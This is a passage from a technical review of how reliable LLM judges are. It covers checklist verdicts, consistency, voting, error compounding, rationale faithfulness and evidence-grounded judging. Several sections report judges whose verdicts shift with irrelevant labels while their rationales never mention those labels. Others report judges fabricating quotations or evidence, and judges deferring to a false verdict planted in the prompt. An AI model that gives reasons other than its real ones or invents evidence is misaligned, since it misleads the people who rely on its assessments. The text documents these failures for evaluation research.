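and macro-F1 is the mean over the three labels. For the program that always prints "yes", F1 is 1110/1208 = 0.92 on "yes" and zero on the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.31.

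The table compares some of the runs. Its last three columns, explained below, show how often a verdict changed when nothing relevant had changed.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same input again | New prompt layout | Reworded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
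| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 0.59 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The small model Qwen3.5-4B has higher accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first by macro-F1, with Qwen3.5-4B far behind. The macro-F1 ranking matters more to someone looking for broken requirements, although it depends heavily on only 33 "partial" cases.

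The judges did worst on those "partial" cases. Most of them labelled a partly met requirement "yes" more often than "partial". A checklist that allows only yes and no would hide this. InFoBench, for instance, counts a length requirement as failed if one review out of ten is too long, but a judge that treats partly met requirements as met would pass it.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Lee and colleagues produced the last three columns by changing one thing at a time. They first ran each judge five times on the same input with random sampling on, and the table gives the share of pairs of runs in which a verdict differed. They then turned random sampling off and changed the prompt's layout, for example by reordering the requirements. Finally, they restored the original prompt and reworded or rearranged the response in ways that didn't change any correct label.

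A reviewer may care more about whether a verdict changed at all in five runs. Verdicts changed for 35% of requirements with Llama 3.2 3B, 24% with Qwen3.5-4B and 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Surprisingly, most models' verdicts varied most on instructions with only two requirements. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer lists may state each requirement more explicitly.

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but it could make verdicts less stable. With reasoning, the share of requirements on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed at least once in five runs rose from 3% to 14%. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, as with the program that always prints "yes". For most models, changing the layout or wording corrected wrong verdicts about as often as it made right ones wrong.

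Some current judges rarely change their verdicts when rerun. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. It was also the best of four models at matching experts' verdicts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs.

### Research reports and coding sessions

Most of the text that judges check in MCJudgeBench is short. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests judges on much longer material. Of its 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern full records of a coding agent's work, including its messages, tool calls and failed attempts, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked all the disagreements. They had already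 removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or that nobody could verify from the material.

Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was best on coding, with 89.4%. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, a comparison that slightly favours them because the final labels were based on their own labels. On clearly worded requirements, the best judges of spring 2026 were therefore about as accurate as a careful human annotator. Weaker judges fell behind mostly on coding. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, scored 89.3% on research reports but 70.8% on coding.

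The researchers read the wrong verdicts and found two main kinds. Sometimes a judge passes an answer that meets only part of a requirement. One requirement said that a table row about a study had to include its title, its F-test and its industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that contained the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. At other times a judge fails an answer for lacking something the requirement doesn't include. One answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it because the answer did not explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

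A judge may also answer a slightly different question from the one on the checklist. In an example the researchers condensed from a real case, a user asks a coding assistant for a secret key. The assistant correctly refuses, but its refusal reveals a hidden rule it was told not to mention. The checklist item requires the assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge answers "yes" because the assistant refused to reveal secrets.

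Whether to check requirements in separate calls or together also depends on the length of the material. Peng and colleagues tested six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. With four requirements per call instead of one, accuracy on research reports changed by at most two points. On coding, all six judges lost accuracy with four or five per call, and Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points with four. The exact sizes of the coding losses are uncertain because the coding sample probably contains only about 30 unmet requirements. Still, combining several requirements in one call seems unwise when the evidence is scattered over a long record.

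Stricter prompts did not improve accuracy for every judge. When told to pass a requirement only if the agent had met it explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B became 12 points more accurate on coding, but Kimi K2.6 became 9 points less accurate.

### Would more votes or more judges help?

If a judge's errors are partly random, asking it several times and taking the majority should remove some of them. Suppose the judge gives the right verdict on a requirement with probability *p*. With three independent votes, the majority is right with probability

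*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If each vote is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability 0.78 when *p* = 0.7, but only 0.22 when *p* = 0.3. Voting therefore raises accuracy on requirements the judge usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. In tests by Peng and colleagues, five votes improved results by up to four points on coding and about one point on research reports, and further votes changed little. For gpt-oss-120b on coding, nine votes were 3.6 points worse than one. It was usually wrong on 20% of the requirements there, and adding votes made the majority more likely to be wrong on them.

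A different judge can correct such errors only if it makes different ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 may be able to correct each other, since their errors on RuVerBench overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. But this is still more than chance would produce, because accurate judges make few errors. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%.

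Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger agreement on errors. They selected the cases where Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities, not text, was most confidently wrong on graded criteria. Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Combining the judges never improved statistically significantly on the best one. These criteria were vaguer than those in RuVerBench, and the judges may have shared a reading of them that differed from the raters'. For example, all three gave lower levels than the raters on six of seven sets.

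The same study has some of the newest figures for yes-or-no criteria, from September 2026. With separate calls, the three judges matched teaching assistants' labels on 76% to 79% of criteria for chemistry answers. On criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot replies to health questions, they matched the physicians' majority verdict on 70% to 80%. The judges were cheaper models than the leading ones. Physicians sometimes disagree with each other too, and on a small sample of 50 items, an individual physician matched the others 87% of the time.

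Stronger models also disagree about HealthBench. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 criteria. At least one model must be wrong on each of the other 18.5%, so their average error rate is at least about 6%. It could be much higher, since they may also agree on wrong verdicts.

### The wording of the question

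The checklist's questions can be part of the problem. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested this with explanations of rejected applications. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a rejection. A language model explains that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be rejected again because of the home.

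Arunkumar wrote the rules as a program, which can determine exactly whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three judges then rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5 on whether the reasons were true. Many of these high ratings may have been deserved, since most explanations did name a real reason. But the ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a real reason from those that didn't, and they were almost as poor at indicating whether the advice could work.

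The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named would get the application approved. Arunkumar measured how well these ratings worked by the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one, where 0.5 means guessing.

| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
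| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

GPT-6 Luna answered the concrete question almost as well as the program, and did equally well when the prompt contained only that question. The improvement depends on the judge, though. Without the program, nobody could have told that Qwen3.8 27B was much less reliable than Gemma.

GPT-6 Luna's rating of an explanation's overall quality was a better guide to whether the advice could work when the question about outcomes came first (0.94) than when Luna was asked only about quality (0.89). When a judge answers several questions in a single pass, one question can therefore influence the answer to the next, which helped in this case.

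### How errors add up

Even a small error rate matters when a response has to pass every item on a long list. Lists of ten are not unusual, and the system prompts in one group that Pan and colleagues used have an average of 9.8 requirements. If each verdict is wrong with probability *e* and the errors are independent, all ten verdicts are right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>10</sup>.

| Error rate per verdict | All ten verdicts right |
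|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |

If each response has ten requirements and the judge's errors are independent, a judge that is right on 95% of requirements would make at least one mistake on about two responses in five. To judge nine responses in ten without a mistake, it would have to be right on about 99% of requirements.

Whether these mistakes change the result depends on their direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences and so knew which points each one contained. A sentence about something closely related often took the place of a missing point. Haiku got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, nearly all in one direction. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those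 present.

Suppose a response passes only if the judge accepts all ten points. With these two error rates and independent errors, a complete answer would pass 99% of the time (0.999<sup>10</sup>), and an answer with one point missing would wrongly pass about 10% of the time (0.104 × 0.999<sup>9</sup>). If the error rates were swapped, only a third of complete answers would pass. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these two judges. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which uses the same all-or-nothing rule, therefore separately reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail.

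With a lower pass mark, errors on single points are less likely to change the overall decision, but they still can when a response scores near the mark. When Zhu required six of the ten points, 10% of Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were wrong, about twice its error rate on single points. When Zhu required four, 4% were wrong.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a judge that misreads a response may get several points wrong at once. Haiku made 85 errors in 180 answers. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 38% of the answers. If each fell in a different answer, they would affect 47%, and if they fell in as few answers as possible, only 5%. Zhu found that the errors did cluster, both within answers and by question. Clustering leaves more answers free of errors but increases the number of errors in the rest.

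It can also make the errors easier to fix. Five of the 130 points on the lists accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a sensible place to start.

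## Does the judge's written reason explain its verdict?

Zhu could trace Haiku's errors to particular points because the answers came from prepared sentences. A reviewer rarely has such a key, and will usually turn to the judge's rationale to find out whether a verdict is right. How much the rationale helps depends on whether it is:

- stable: the judge gives the same reasons each time it assesses the same response
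- faithful: the reasons are the factors that in fact determined the verdict
- correct: the reasons are true, cover what matters and support the verdict

A rationale can have any of these properties without the others. If a judge rejects the pond-and-fox response on one run because "tree" contains an "e", and on the next because "near" does, its reasons are correct but unstable. If the prompt mentions that a child wrote the response, and the judge answers "no" for that reason but cites "tree", its rationale is correct but not faithful. In the bookseller example, GPT-4's rationale was incorrect, but it was faithful if its addition error produced the verdict.

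Someone who only wants to know whether a verdict is right can check the stated reasons against the response, even if the judge reached its verdict some other way. Whether those reasons actually produced the verdict matters more to someone who wants to fix the judge or suspects it of bias.

### The same verdict for changing reasons

Shergadwala measured stability on two simulated human-resources applications. One turns notes about an employee into a performance review, and the other writes a "career vision statement" from a worker's history and goals. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek R1 model) wrote 320 texts from 80 invented profiles. The same four models then judged every text by answering yes-or-no questions, with a short justification for each answer. Each judge assessed every text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 judgments. The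 temperature was zero, so the outputs should have varied as little as possible.

On average, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. Comparing their justifications takes more work, because two sentences can give the same reason in different words. A program first reduces each justification to its core: the number if the question is about a count, the quoted words if it is about a phrase, and otherwise the main assertion without filler words. A language model then converts these cores into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors that almost coincide. The threshold is strict enough to put "155" and "156" in different groups. For each question,

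stability = runs in the largest group / all runs.

| Question | Application | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text within 200 words? | performance review | 19% |
| Is the statement within its word limit? | vision statement | 30% |
| Is the vision action-oriented? | vision statement | 35% |
| Is the tone constructive? | performance review | 71% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | vision statement | 83% |
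| Are there at least two project examples? | performance review | 96% |
| Does a specific phrase introduce the area for growth? | performance review | 99% |

When checking a 200-word limit, a judge might report 185 words on one run and 192 on the next for the same text. A text has only one word count, so on average at least 81% of the counts for the performance reviews must have been wrong, assuming every justification contained one. The verdicts could still be right, since both counts are under the limit. But a judge that miscounts this way can't be trusted with a text of 198 words, and a reviewer who sees only one justification can't tell that the number is a guess.

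Changing reasons are less clearly a fault when the question is subjective. "Transform" and "lead" are both reasonable evidence that a vision statement is action-oriented, and a person who answered the question twice might also pick different words. The method can also treat reasons as different when only their form differs. When asked whether a file contained the required fields, the judges sometimes named the fields and sometimes wrote that all of them were present, which probably explains why stability was only 72% on that question.

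Reasons can be stable because they are vague. Shergadwala found that the judges' reasons on subjective questions varied least when they made a broad assertion, such as that the headline is a punchy slogan. Such an assertion repeats the question and gives a reader nothing to check. So a low stability score proves that the reasons are wrong when the question is about a count, but proves little when the question is about tone.

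A verdict is still harder to contest when the judge's reasons change between runs. If an employee shows that "lead" referred to a former job, the judge may return the same "yes" on a second run and cite "transform" instead. Shergadwala did not measure whether the verdicts were right.

### Labels that change the verdict but not the rationale

Nobody can tell from a rationale alone whether it is faithful, because an invented reason can read exactly like a real one. Researchers therefore change something that should not affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, a faithful rationale should mention what they changed.

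*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used false labels to test whether judges' written reasons explain their verdicts. LLM judges compared two answers to the same question, with a sentence in the prompt saying that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged. On 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with long explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its rationales, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

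The researchers call the difference of 30 percentage points the verdict shift rate. For two labels *a* and *b*,

shift = P(first chosen | first has *a*, second has *b*) − P(first chosen | first has *b*, second has *a*).

The paper describes this measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but the formula gives a net difference, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts must therefore have changed. The acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. Since the label affected at least 30% of the pairs, a faithful judge would have mentioned it in at least 30% of its rationales.

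In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for date and education on 100 pairs of stories. A positive shift is toward the newer or "educated" label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
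| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |

On the ELI5 questions, two of the judges mentioned the dates more often, Gemma 3 in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Mentioning an influence in the rationale warns the reader about it but doesn't remove it.

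Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. Qwen3 mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on the ELI5 questions, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. Some of these rationales may have mentioned the label only to dismiss it. A reviewer who searched rationales for mentions of ethnicity would raise false alarms for Qwen3, and one who searched for mentions of dates would miss all of GPT-4o's shift.

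Not every shift in these tests is a bias. The age of an answer can matter for a scientific question, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. In that case, the judge's only error is omitting a reason it used. The prompt's instructions to consider correctness and clarity and to explain the choice briefly may have encouraged this omission. Using the date is harder to justify for the stories, because it has little to do with their quality.

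The models are also old, and the tasks were question answering and creative writing. The effect may be smaller when a judge checks one objective requirement, because a label is less likely to change the verdict, but the studies did not test this.

### When labels change the rationale itself

A label can also influence the rationale without changing the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used two summaries of the same document that one model had written as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older extractive program, which builds summaries from sentences in the document. The judges compared the summaries under five conditions:

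1. no labels
2. the labels that the researchers had designated as true
3. the same labels, swapped
4. placebo badges that look credible but contain no information
5. swapped labels, followed by the true ones

In the last condition, the judges changed their verdict after the correction in 76% to 85% of cases. The texts had stayed the same, so the labels must have caused many of these changes, although asking a model a second time can also change its verdict.

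The researchers also compared rationales written with and without labels when the verdict was the same. They measured the distance between two rationales as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of their vectors, so identical texts score 0. The average distance was 0.75 to 0.81, which suggests that the judges rewrote their reasons to suit the labels. That is plausible, but the distances are suspiciously high, because unrelated texts, with a cosine near zero, would score only about 0.5.

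Tapwal and colleagues then tried to make the verdict depend on the stated reasons. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with quotations. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it scores the summaries from the notes alone. The scores determine the verdict. With this procedure, the judges changed their verdicts after the correction in only 5% to 22% of cases. They also recognised 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs as ties, which they almost never did with a plain prompt.

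When the prompt listed the four criteria without fixing the evidence first, the judges still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. The list also made them more vulnerable to padding. When the researchers lengthened a summary with redundant text, 48% to 70% of the rationales cited the padding as a merit, compared with 30% to 55% under the plain prompt and 15% to 26% with the fixed notes. The judges may have been crediting length under a criterion such as completeness.

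The judge can still see the labels while it writes its notes, so they can affect which passages it quotes. The experiments covered only summaries and small models, and the researchers report no confidence intervals.

Newer judges can look for evidence with tools, which leaves a record of what they did before writing their final rationale. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) uses these records to study how judges respond to a false "pre-screening" verdict planted in the prompt. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, compare each misled judge's record with that judge's record on the same task without the planted verdict, then classify the error by cause. Some judges stopped investigating too early, some fabricated evidence for the planted verdict, and others reached the correct verdict but then deferred to the planted one. In the last case, a reader of the full record can see the switch even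 if the final rationale omits it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

To find out whether a rationale is correct, someone has to check its contents. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, proposed a systematic way to do this for critiques, texts that point out the flaws in a response. GPT-4 first writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then splits the critiques into atomic claims, the smallest pieces of information that make sense on their own. Two scores follow:

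- precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique
- recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all reference claims

In its rationale, the judge that gave the pond-and-fox response 7 out of 10 praised the imagery and noted that there were two sentences. If the praise counts as true, precision is 100%. Suppose the reference critique makes three claims: the response has two sentences, they are grammatical, and the second breaks the rule about the letter "e". The rationale covers only the first claim, so recall is 33% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 1 × 0.33 / (1 + 0.33) = 0.5. Precision alone would give the rationale a perfect score even though it misses the response's only failure.

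GPT-4 judged single claims in critiques of 100 flawed answers, and its decisions matched the human labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's did. Critiques written by people had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%, compared with 76% and 71% for critiques by Auto-J, a model trained to evaluate responses. People were more accurate but made fewer claims, averaging three per critique while the models averaged eight. The comparison may favour models, because GPT-4 wrote the references and also tends to make many claims. Sun and colleagues add that recall is a poor measure for creative tasks, because many different critiques of a story can be equally good.

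*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar recall measure to 19 newer judges, using the reasons human experts gave for preferring one response to another. Each judge listed its five main reasons before giving its verdict. A language model then matched these one to one with the experts' reasons, so that a vague reason could not count several times. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

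In one of their examples, the instruction was to write ads for a game called "Tips", with a "count limit 100" that the experts read as 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response because the first broke the limit, left out the game's name and used hashtags, though they noted that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 compared the lengths with the limit and gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", accepting the response's own description of its length, and its verdict was right only because that description was true. Across the whole test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but the share of the experts' reasons that o3-mini gave was almost 50% lower than o3's.

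*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with the wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Pro combined the experts' comments on each pair into a reference rationale, then checked whether the judge's rationale contained the decisive points. The table gives results for pairs from the same source Wang and colleagues used.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons |
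|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges' accuracy varies by only five points, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons varies from 12% to 59%. Reasoning reduced this share for GPT-5 and Claude but not for DeepSeek. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share (5.6%), but it wrote and applied the standard for judging the reasons, so its score means little.

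These figures look much better than the 40% that Wang and colleagues report, probably because Lai and colleagues check only whether the rationale contains the decisive points, while Wang and colleagues count every reason the experts gave. A judge that identifies the main fault but leaves out most of the others would do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

Both studies treat a difference from the reference as a defect. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object that a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on unsupported claims. They check instead whether the claims are sound, whether they cover the differences that matter, and whether the verdict follows from them. For the last check, each criterion *k* has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, and the weights add up to 1. A comparison on that criterion lies between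 −1 (strongly for response B) and +1 (strongly for response A). If *L<sub>k</sub>* is the lowest value compatible with the verified parts of the rationale, then

support for A = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>L<sub>k</sub>*,

and the rationale justifies choosing A only if the result is above zero.

Suppose avoiding the letter "e" has a weight of 0.7 and style has a weight of 0.3. A judge prefers response A because A's imagery is clearly better, which puts *L* at 0.5 for style. The rationale doesn't mention the letter, so A could be much worse on that criterion, and *L* is −1. The support is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.55. Everything in the rationale is true, but it doesn't justify the verdict. If the judge had also established that neither response contains an "e", *L* would be 0 for that criterion and the support would be 0.15.

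This method needs no reference rationale, but it relies on language models to extract the claims, verify them and list the differences that matter. These models can be poor at checking reasons, as they were in Arunkumar's test with explanations of rejected applications.

### What people think of the judges' critiques

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people check judges' written critiques. The judges assessed agents that handled customer-service requests or wrote code for data analysis. At each step, the judge wrote a critique and decided whether the agent had made an error. Three data scientists with over ten years' experience then labelled 1,131 critiques of flagged steps as "spot on", as identifying the right location with poor reasoning, or as flagging a step the judge should not have flagged. Agreement among the three, measured on a sample they all labelled,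 was 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge agreed with people on about 88% of error locations and 65% of the reasoning. Their counts for the whole dataset give slightly lower figures.

| Judge | Flagged steps | Right location | Right location and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
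| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |

When the first two judges found a real error, they explained it badly about three times in ten. A developer who trusted these explanations would often look for the fault in the right place but try to fix the wrong thing. More reasoning effort helped gpt-oss-120b considerably, mostly by greatly reducing its false alarms.

The percentages cover only errors that a judge flagged. To find the missed ones, people would have had to assess every step themselves, which the researchers avoided to save time. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b flagged 362 steps that the annotators accepted as errors, while Qwen3 flagged only 216 such steps on the same tasks. So although Qwen3 has the best percentages in the table, it must have missed at least 146 errors that gpt-oss-120b found. A reviewer who reads only Qwen3's critiques of the steps it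 flagged would not see these errors.

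## Can a judge supply evidence that a reader can check?

A judge's critique can be wrong even when it points to a real error, so it helps if the reader can check evidence besides the judge's argument, such as a passage from a source, the output of a program or the state of a file. The judge may still draw the wrong conclusion from that evidence, but the reader can examine it and disagree.

### VERDI

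Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, describe a judge of this kind from the job site Indeed. It checks generated texts about applicants against their résumés, in a single call:

1. The judge extracts each factual claim. In the paper's invented example, the text says that an applicant has five years of Python experience, led a team of 12 and is a certified AWS Solutions Architect.
2. It looks for evidence for each claim. The résumé contains "Python 2019-2024" and "AWS SAA-C03, 2023", so the judge marks the first and third claims as verified. It finds no mention of leading a team and marks that claim as fabricated.
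3. It combines the results. One fabricated claim is enough for a "no".

These steps raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy in judging whether the claims were supported to 88.1%, from 80.5% with one question about the whole text. Accuracy fell on two other questions, from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed that 67 labels were outdated. But the two drops amount to roughly 105 verdicts, so some were probably real errors by the model.

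A program then searches the judge's output for signs that the verdict is unreliable. It computes three main signals:

- alignment: the share of steps whose conclusion supports the verdict
- margin: the share of claims on the majority side
- grounding: the share of quoted text that the program finds in the source

For the last signal, the program treats a quotation as found if at least 80% of its tokens match, and gives longer quotations more weight. It also counts words, negations, quotations and hedges such as "unclear". A regression combines all seven numbers into a confidence score. The table shows how often a correct verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

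| Judge | News summaries | Wikipedia claims | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.56 | not tested |

A common alternative is to use the probability the model assigns to its "yes" or "no". For GPT-4.1 mini, this probability scored only 0.37 to 0.52, because the model almost always assigned its answer a probability above 99.9%.

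People can use the scores to decide which verdicts to check. When GPT-5.4 mini judged whether details such as dates and quantities matched the source, the least certain 23% of its verdicts contained 88% of its errors. Accuracy on the rest was 97%, compared with 84% overall. This cut-off worked best in the test, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

Qi and colleagues don't report the quotation check's effect separately, so it is unclear how much it contributes. On Indeed's data, the three main signals together scored 0.72, while the simple counts alone scored 0.84. Alignment can also be low when the verdict follows correctly from the rule. In the résumé example, only one of the three steps supports the "no", so alignment should be one third (the paper gives two thirds). High alignment on a wrong verdict is a more serious problem. On the Wikipedia claims, 59% of the errors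 had an alignment of at least 0.8. In these cases the judge's reasoning was consistent but wrong, and a reader can find the error only by reading the source.

### What a matching quotation proves

Even a program that checks quotations against the source can be too lenient. Suppose a résumé says "I did not lead the migration team" and the judge quotes it as "I did lead the migration team". Every word of the quotation is in the source, so a test that counts matching words would accept it.

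An exact search would reject a quotation that does not appear in the cited source. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a program that accepts a quotation only if it appears in the source as one unbroken passage and has at least two words and eight characters. The program ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks.

Exact searches can also reject genuine quotations. *TenetBench* (2026) tests whether models follow professional codes of ethics, and in 1,343 verdicts its judge quoted part of an answer as evidence of a violation. An exact search found 62.3% of the quotations. It missed 288 because the judge had left out formatting symbols, and another 133 because the judge had shortened or reordered the text. The remaining 85 were nowhere in the answers. The judge had given identical verdicts in three runs on 300 records, so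 checking its consistency did not reveal that it sometimes invented quotations.

A genuine quotation may still not support the claim. "Python 2019-2024" is in the résumé, but those dates could cover from just over four years to almost six. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines clinical claims backed by quotations from guidelines, distinguishes claims that overstate the quotation from claims that add something that isn't in it. "Five years" may overstate the résumé, and "five years at a bank" would add to it.

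*OpenBioRQ* (2026) used LLM judges to estimate how often the research papers a model cites support its claims. Of 3,342 citations by DeepSeek-V4 to papers that exist, GLM-5.1 rated 41% as fully supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as not supporting it. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the last figure was 8%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

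Someone therefore has to read the quotation and decide what it shows. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a second model call does this. It must also confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Code can do part of this work for claims that compare numbers. It requires a quotation for each number and, if the judge gives a year, rejects any quotation that doesn't name that year. A model still judges whether the passage supports the claim, and a reader can repeat that judgment.

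A judge can also quote evidence accurately and then disregard it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which judges ruled for or against a claim despite substantial evidence on both sides. When they had to list the evidence first, they usually included the counter-evidence and ruled against it anyway. Two open models did so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases.

A program can catch this kind of contradiction. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and states its confidence. The program changes the verdict to "not enough information" if no passage whose label matches the verdict has a confidence of at least 0.6. It does the same if some passages are labeled as supporting and others as refuting, and the judge has not declared a conflict. These rules make the verdict agree with the judge's reading of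 the passages, but that reading can be wrong.

A quotation can't prove that something is missing from a text. To check a verdict that a résumé never mentions leading a team, a reader has to search the whole résumé, so the record of such a verdict must include the full source.

### Judges that look for evidence

All these checks assume that the judge already has the right source. Many current judges can instead retrieve documents, run code or inspect files before they decide. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether such a system checks anything. The system must have at least one step that obtains evidence, tests a specific claim or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check's findings, and it must use the result in a later step or in the verdict.

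| Procedure | Counts as checking? |
|---|---|
| The judge runs tests or retrieves documents, then uses the results | yes |
| Several judges each test a different claim, and a program combines the results | yes |
| One judge reads another's critique and reconsiders | yes |
| Several judges score the whole response independently, then vote | no |
| The same, but each judge plays a different character, such as a critic or a scientist | no |
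| The judge writes a plan but doesn't carry out its checks | no |

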